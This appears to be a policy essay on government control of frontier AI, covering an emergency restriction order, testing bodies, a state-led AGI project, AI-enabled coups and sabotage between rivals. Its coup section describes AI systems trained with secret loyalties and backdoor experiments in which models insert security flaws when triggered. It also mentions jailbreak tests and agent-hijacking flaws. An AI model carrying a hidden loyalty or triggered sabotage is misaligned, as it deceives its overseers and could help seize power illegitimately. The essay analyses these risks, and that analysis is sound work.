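The Fable 5 order also raises doubts about the government's competence. Determined users have found jailbreaks for nearly every model, so finding one proves little. An official deciding whether to restrict Fable 5 would need to know how often the jailbreak worked, what dangerous help it produced, whether people could get the same help from other models, and how quickly Anthropic could block it.

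Government researchers can measure how well a model resists jailbreaks. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main public testing body, compared a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, with American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. If CAISI made a similar comparison for Fable 5, the government didn't publish it.

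CAISI is much smaller than the UK AI Security Institute:

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | About £66 million a year in 2025, roughly $88 million |
| Staff | Probably a few dozen | More than 100 technical staff |
| Examples of published work | Tests of DeepSeek's models, research on hijacking AI agents | Inspect, a free program for testing models; a report on trends across more than 30 models; comparisons of hacking ability |
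| Legal power to stop a release | None of its own | None |

These figures are one or two years old, and both governments may have spent more since Mythos appeared. A small team can still do useful work. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But a few dozen people would struggle to test every important release from five or more companies, especially if they had to finish each review within 30 days.

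The NSA has far more hacking experts, and the June order relies on classified tests. But the agency would also be judging models it has a use for. The Cairo Review cites reports that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, so the agency might prefer to keep a model with that ability to itself. Because the tests are classified, nobody outside the government can check the results.

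CAISI's independence is uncertain too. In the spring, the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary testing, but it soon took the page down. When CAISI published its results on DeepSeek, the commerce secretary presented them as proof of American dominance. The measurements may be sound, but a company that had quarreled with the administration might worry about how officials would use a bad score.

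Nationalizing Anthropic would bring its researchers into the government, which would solve the staffing problem for a while. It would not provide independent judgment, because the researchers would still be testing their employer's product. Paying for a better testing body would be far cheaper. The British institute's budget is about a fifth of 1 percent of what Anthropic must spend on computing in an average year under contracts it can't cancel. The objection from competence is therefore a good reason to distrust decisions like the one on Fable 5, but a government could overcome much of it with money and a few years of hiring.

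### Elected officials and company executives

Despite his insults, Hegseth's central argument against Anthropic was reasonable. Americans can't vote Dario Amodei out of office as they can a president. Armed forces buy from thousands of companies and couldn't operate if each one decided which missions its product could serve. Amodei accepts much of this, and wrote that military decisions belong to the military and not to private companies.

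Michael's best example is a meeting on December 4, 2025, at which, according to his sworn declaration, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander facing an attack should not have to wait for a software company to answer the phone. However, Anthropic could not technically enforce the limits, so a commander could have ignored them and still used the model, though doing so would have broken a contract.

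A company that refuses to sell something also doesn't veto its use if the buyer can get it elsewhere. Hegseth himself said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its deal three days later. The Pentagon would have a much stronger case if only Anthropic made a model that the military needed to defend the country. By refusing, Anthropic would then decide what the military could do, and a democracy could reasonably insist on making that decision itself.

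A company's own limits on how its AI is used don't dependably protect the public either. Anthropic could drop its limits on surveillance at any time without asking anyone outside the company, and it dropped its pledge to pause development in the same month as the Pentagon dispute. OpenAI can end its contract if the government breaks the terms, but it would first have to find out about the breach, and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

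But Congress is elected too, and much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent was legal because Congress had not forbidden it. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop police and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never passed it. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a defense secretary can rewrite it. Duffy argues that Congress should set the limits on AI in war and surveillance. As the February deadline approached, four leading senators sent a letter asking both sides to keep talking.

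A law against mass surveillance with AI would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model. It would also address Hegseth's complaint, since elected politicians would have made the rule. This is better than leaving the decision to either Hegseth or Amodei, and it doesn't require public ownership.

### What a law on emergency restrictions would need

Supporters of public control can argue that both disputes show the harm done when officials improvise their powers. Officials stretched a procurement law to punish Anthropic and probably used export controls to take a model off the market, because Congress had never written a law for either situation. A law written for such cases could specify which agency decides, what evidence it needs and how a company can appeal.

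The Pentagon case shows that written procedures may not be enough. The 2018 law normally requires 30 days' notice and a chance to respond. The Pentagon skipped these steps with Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit excused this as harmless. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation during the case. It said Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" and was reluctant to interfere with the military during a war. According to Duffy, the government had publicly used the law only once before it designated Anthropic, in 2025, against a Swiss cybersecurity company with Russian ties.

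Congress could make the procedures harder to ignore. An emergency restriction on a model could expire after 14 days, the usual limit for a federal court order issued without hearing the other side, unless a judge extended it. The law could require the agency to give its evidence to the company, or to a judge with a security clearance if the evidence was secret. It could also cancel any restriction that officials imposed without following the required steps, so that a court could not call the omission harmless. The strictest phase of the Fable 5 order lasted about 14 days, so such a law would not have stopped officials from acting on a real danger.

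These safeguards depend on a company that is willing to go to court. Anthropic spent months fighting the Pentagon and won at least half of what it wanted. The managers of a state-owned laboratory could not easily sue the president who appointed them, so a law on public ownership would have to give that right to someone else, such as an independent inspector, the laboratory's employees or members of Congress. American courts usually refuse to hear lawsuits by individual members of Congress over the president's use of power, which leaves the inspector and the employees. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

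## A single state-led AGI project

The most ambitious plan for government control would merge the research of the leading American AI companies into one government-directed program. Its supporters expect superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon ever built, and they don't trust private companies to guard it. Critics worry that a president who controlled the only such project might no longer need anyone's cooperation to stay in power. They also fear that China would sabotage or attack the project before it was finished.

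### Aschenbrenner's case for "The Project"

The fullest argument for a single state-led AGI project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* by Aschenbrenner (2024). It assumes that AGI will arrive soon. Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and expected AGI systems to automate AI research and produce superintelligence by 2030.

He also assumes that superintelligence would decide wars. He thinks a lead of a few months over China might be enough, and that the entire American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He therefore puts superintelligence in the same class as nuclear weapons, even though it would also have civilian uses.

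He thought private companies couldn't keep superintelligence from China's spies. Good enough security would require strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and guarded data centers, and he thought this alone almost justified a government project. He also wanted a single chain of command. A chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have kept the American military in check for centuries, but OpenAI's unusual governance failed its first test in 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and had to take him back.

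Lastly, Aschenbrenner thinks regulation is too slow for some decisions. Suppose safety tests look ambiguous and researchers want to delay the next training run by three months, but spies report that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He thinks competing companies might carry on training without the delay.

Aschenbrenner expected the companies to join the project more or less voluntarily, perhaps through a joint venture, and to deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Dubach therefore goes too far in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* by describing the plan as the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. Under the plan, Congress would approve trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the danger had passed, companies could sell civilian versions of the technology, as Boeing did with airliners after building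 bombers.

The argument depends mostly on its claims about timing and military power. If AI strengthens armies gradually, as electricity did, several countries can keep up and no single laboratory holds a decisive weapon. The security claim also depends on the state keeping secrets better than companies do, and the theft of the NSA's hacking tools makes that less certain. The danger of an all-powerful chief executive is real, but a law on who may command military AI would address part of it without a merger.

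Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting that the government will take over, whether or not it should. If he is right, officials should prepare, but that doesn't make the project a good idea.

### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a similar proposal. The first item in its *Recommendations* is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. MeriTalk counted 32 recommendations in that year's report, six of them about competition with China over new technology.

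The proposal was milder than its name. The Commission wanted the government to sign long-term contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the defense secretary to give their supplies the highest priority rating for defense orders. The companies would have kept their existing owners, with the government as a very large customer.

The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare". This was fair. DeepSeek's founder had said he was aiming for AGI, but there was little public evidence of a Chinese government program for the United States to race against.

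Congress has not created the program. Its December 2025 defense law instead required the Pentagon to set up a committee to study AGI. The closest thing to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025 and compared in urgency to the Manhattan Project. It links the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data to speed up research, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are private partners.

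### Which of the forecasts have held

| Aschenbrenner's forecast | His date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI brings in more than $100 billion a year | 2025 or 2026 | Held for the industry as a whole |
| Models beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving | 2025 or 2026 | Largely held on written tests |
| A frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself | Before the project starts | Mostly held, though the known victims were not critical infrastructure |
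| Officials discover that China has infiltrated the companies | Before the project starts | No public proof |
| Washington asks whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026 or 2027 | Partly held |
| The project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not started |
| Superintelligence | 2030 | Too early to judge |

His forecasts about the technology have held up better than those about the government. Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of about $81 billion in early December. Specialists with doctorates score about 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and leading models had passed 90 percent by the end of 2025. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. That dispute is still open, partly because people disagree about what would count as AGI.

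Aschenbrenner's low opinion of the companies' security has also held up, since reviewers still place OpenAI and Anthropic no higher than the middle of RAND's scale. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory, though outsiders can't check this. After a year of research, the report also concludes that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

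The government has not behaved as Aschenbrenner expected. The break-ins of 2026 were close to the kind of warning he had in mind, but they led to a voluntary accord and many unfinished bills. The Pentagon spent much of the year trying to get rid of Anthropic. Aschenbrenner could reply that he predicted a sudden change, like March 2020, when the United States went from ignoring Covid to shutting down within weeks. That makes his forecast difficult to test before the end of 2028.

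### One project compared with several

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought, a group that studies how societies could prepare for advanced AI, make the most careful comparison of one project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A merger would end most of the racing between American companies, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that this would help as much as it seems. They argue that regulation could also restrain the companies, and that competition does some good because companies look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research to appear responsible.

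The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If five American companies with equal computing power combined it for one training run, the fivefold increase would be worth about one year of normal growth, since Epoch AI has estimated that the computing used in the largest runs grows four- to fivefold a year. In principle, the project could spend that year on safety work without losing its lead.

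But this gain comes only once, and the project would have to take chips away from paying customers to get it. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could use up some of the year. China might merge its own companies in response or try harder to steal the results. Officials who had promoted the project as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause when a pause would help most.

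Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No other American laboratory would have the knowledge to expose wrongdoing inside the project. With no domestic competitor, the project would have little reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have to use weaker ones. Because a president has limited time, the project would also work more closely with the White House than any one of five companies could.

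Their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good for this reason, but they call the question very unclear. They put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks the danger is much greater could reasonably care more about ending the race than about concentrated power.

Davidson and Hadshar also dispute that a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the sales and both make money. A government that wants AI for national security can also buy it under contract from several companies, as it buys aircraft.

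### How AI could make coups easier

A ruler who wants to break the law usually needs many people's help. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. One commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the building and that he had not done so. The soldiers mostly held back, and 190 lawmakers got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon gave in about six hours after declaring it.

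Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a president rely on obedient machines instead of people. Autonomous drones and robots could replace soldiers, and AI systems could do the work of intelligence analysts and civil servants.

A plot is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 50 people, that chance rises to about 60 percent. These figures are only an illustration, because real conspirators influence one another.

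Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that secret loyalties would make the danger worse. Somebody could train an AI system to serve a particular person while it appears to work normally. If the system later helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. A few loyal military systems might be enough for a coup, since small forces have succeeded when nobody else intervened.

Experiments suggest that secret loyalties are technically possible. In 2024, researchers led by Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. The following year, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the team that could only use the model failed. Outside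 inspectors may therefore be able to find a secret loyalty, but they would need the kind of access that a secret government project is least likely to allow.

The other danger is that a small group could have exclusive access to a model far better than any other, and use it to plan a takeover, hack opponents' computers and design weapons. When several developers are at about the same level, the group's opponents can use a similar model from another developer. A single project would remove those other developers and put the best model close to the person who already commands the armed forces.

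Today's models can't replace the roughly 1.3 million people on active duty in the US armed forces, and nobody knows when AI systems might be able to. But anyone who accepts Aschenbrenner's premises has to take this objection seriously, because an AI powerful enough to defeat China's military could presumably also defeat the president's opponents at home.

### Whether private companies would be safer

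Supporters of a state-led project can reply that companies concentrate power too. *AI-Enabled Coups* covers chief executives as well as heads of state, and whoever holds two special shares in Anthropic controls the company, even if the other shareholders object. Exclusive access doesn't require a government project either. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 50 partners access to one of its most dangerous models.

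The chief executive of an AI company would find it harder than a president to seize power. The executive has no legal authority over soldiers and would have to place secretly loyal models in the armed forces without being caught. If the Pentagon bought its systems from several developers, a secret loyalty in one company's drones would not give the executive control of the rest. But an executive may answer to almost nobody, while a president has to face elections, courts and Congress.

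Several companies can restrain one another only if none of them gets far ahead. The first company to automate its research could leave the others behind within months. Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models that are nearly as good as its best. It might also have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Selling weights would help protect against a domestic coup, but it would also make theft easier.

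One advantage of a single project is that it could pause without losing customers to an American competitor. A law that made every company pause at once would achieve the same thing without concentrating power, but Congress would have to pass it, and officials would have to enforce it at several companies during what might be a hectic year.

### Checks inside a government project

Another reply is that the project's designers could limit its power from the beginning. Aschenbrenner wanted Congress involved and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's main leaders. By contrast, most of Congress and even the vice president knew nothing about the Manhattan Project while it was underway. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines what would happen if the US government took direct control of AGI development and proposes seven safety features.

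One option, proposed by Forethought, is for the project to do only the initial training and safety testing, then give many private companies models close to its best to adapt and sell. This would preserve some competition and give people outside the government powerful AI of their own. Congress, the courts and independent inspectors could also have the same models as the president's staff, which would help them understand what the project was doing.

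The project could also have several overseers. The law could require more than one official to approve a large training run or a military use, and could bar any one person from commanding enough AI weapons to seize power. Auditors who reported to Congress could look for secret loyalties. Many steps in handling nuclear weapons similarly require two people to act together. But American nuclear procedures don't require anyone to approve the president's decision to launch, so they protect against a rogue officer better than against a rogue president.

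If the project published rules for its models' behavior, outsiders could see which orders the models are supposed to refuse. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation such plots have always needed. But the constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company also makes some specialized models that don't fully fit it. A military model would be the most important one for published rules to cover.

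The 2026 break-ins also showed that models don't reliably behave as their developers intend. An AI system that can refuse illegal orders has to judge which orders are illegal, sometimes within seconds and without the full facts. It could refuse so readily that it disables an army in a legitimate war, or so rarely that the rule offers little protection.

Davidson and Hadshar have not seen a convincing explanation of what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it. Competitors are a stronger check because a president can't dismiss them by order. A government project that shared its models widely would preserve some of that protection, but only as long as it kept sharing them.

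### Why China might sabotage the project

Even an accountable American project would look dangerous to the Chinese government. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals because it may use the AI to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The rivals therefore have reason to act first, by secretly disrupting training runs, hacking data centers or even bombing them.

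Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists and could keep the peace, because no country would attempt a grab for superintelligence that its rivals would wreck. (Wang has since joined Meta to lead its own attempt to build superintelligence.)

They support their argument with examples from the early nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s considered crippling China's nuclear program. But the United States held back both times, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Other countries did bomb nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but those three had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States has thousands.

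Hidden sabotage therefore seems more likely than a missile strike. Around 2010 a computer program called Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have created, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran soon replaced them. A similar attack might only delay an AI project by months, and the two governments might disagree about whether it was an act of war.

An AI project with the best possible security would also make the standoff less stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that for the standoff to hold, security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage one another's work. Hendrycks and colleagues want more openness about data centers for this reason, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to lock them down.

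Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use Aschenbrenner's own premises against him. Suppose superintelligence really would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know it. If Chinese spies can get into the American project, China will keep up by stealing its work. If they can't, China may feel that it has to attack. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations:

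- China has not realized how important superintelligence is, in which case there is no race to win.
- The United States can hide its progress, which is unlikely for a project that needs enormous amounts of electricity and construction.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning, in which case the race is close and the United States has no time to spare for safety.

### What winning would be worth

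Katzke and Futerman argue that both countries would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, provided each could trust the other not to. In their numerical example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p*, and racing is worth

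*2p + 1 × (1 − p) = p + 1*.

On these numbers, a country needs only a little trust to justify holding back. It should do so if 10*p* is greater than *p* + 1, which is true when *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11 percent.

The result depends heavily on how many points a lone winner gets:

| Value of winning alone | How confident a country must be that the other will hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 11% |
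| 9 | More than 50% |
| More than 11 | No level of confidence is enough |

In the last case, racing is better whatever the other country does, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman disagree with Aschenbrenner mainly about what victory would be worth. They give it a low value because the winner might lose control of its AI, lose its democracy or have to fight a war on the way, while he thinks an American victory could save the free world.

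Katzke and Futerman also explain why a frightened government might race anyway. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead. An agreement with China would change their minds only if it brought the chance of China building one below 10 percent, so it would need inspections both sides trusted.

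Researchers were still developing this argument in 2026. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Taiwan produces most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there could also cripple the American project.

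These objections apply to racing, whoever owns the laboratory. If OpenAI were about to build superintelligence, China would have nearly as much reason to sabotage it as to sabotage a government project. A government project would make the military purpose harder to deny and give saboteurs a single target. But a president could stop it more easily than five separate companies, and foreign inspectors could monitor it more easily, so it could help an international agreement if the government wanted one.

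### A project shared between countries

Several countries could instead build AGI together. Aschenbrenner wanted close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea in his project, partly as a check on American power. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, has studied the idea in more detail. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* weighs the idea's advantages and drawbacks and includes a draft treaty in plain English.

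MacAskill and Hadshar took Intelsat as a model in a 2025 paper. Intelsat was an international organization that built and ran communications satellites. It began in 1964 under American leadership, launched its first satellite the next year and sold its services commercially. The American member, a private company called Comsat, started with about 61 percent of the votes. Important decisions also needed votes from other members, so the United States could block a proposal but not pass one alone. A new agreement in 1973 limited any member to 40 percent.

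A similar arrangement for AGI would answer part of the objection about concentrated power, because an American president can dismiss inspectors general but not the British or Dutch government. Some allies would also have leverage. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If the United States took over the project's data centers, its partners could stop supplying equipment, though this would matter much less once the superintelligence was finished.

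An international project like Intelsat would have considerable drawbacks. Members would have to agree on safety rules while the technology changed every few months. More governments would have access to the project's secrets, and one careless member could expose them all. Intelsat carried telephone calls, which gave its members little reason to fear one another, whereas AGI could be used as a weapon. The United States might refuse to give foreign governments a say over its most powerful weapon, especially if it believed it could build it alone.

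A coalition without China would also remain at risk of sabotage. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a competing network, Intersputnik, in 1971. China would have stronger reasons to build its own superintelligence, because Beijing might see an allied project as a larger version of the American one.

Including China would reduce that danger, but governments have tried something similar before and failed. In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage the dangerous parts of atomic energy. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, would not accept those terms.

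An agreement not to build superintelligence would require less trust than a shared laboratory, because the countries would not have to give one another their best models. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary commercial AI. That may be too optimistic, since both use the same kinds of chips and companies already train very large models for commercial customers. Inspectors would probably need to see what the data centers were running as well as how big they were.
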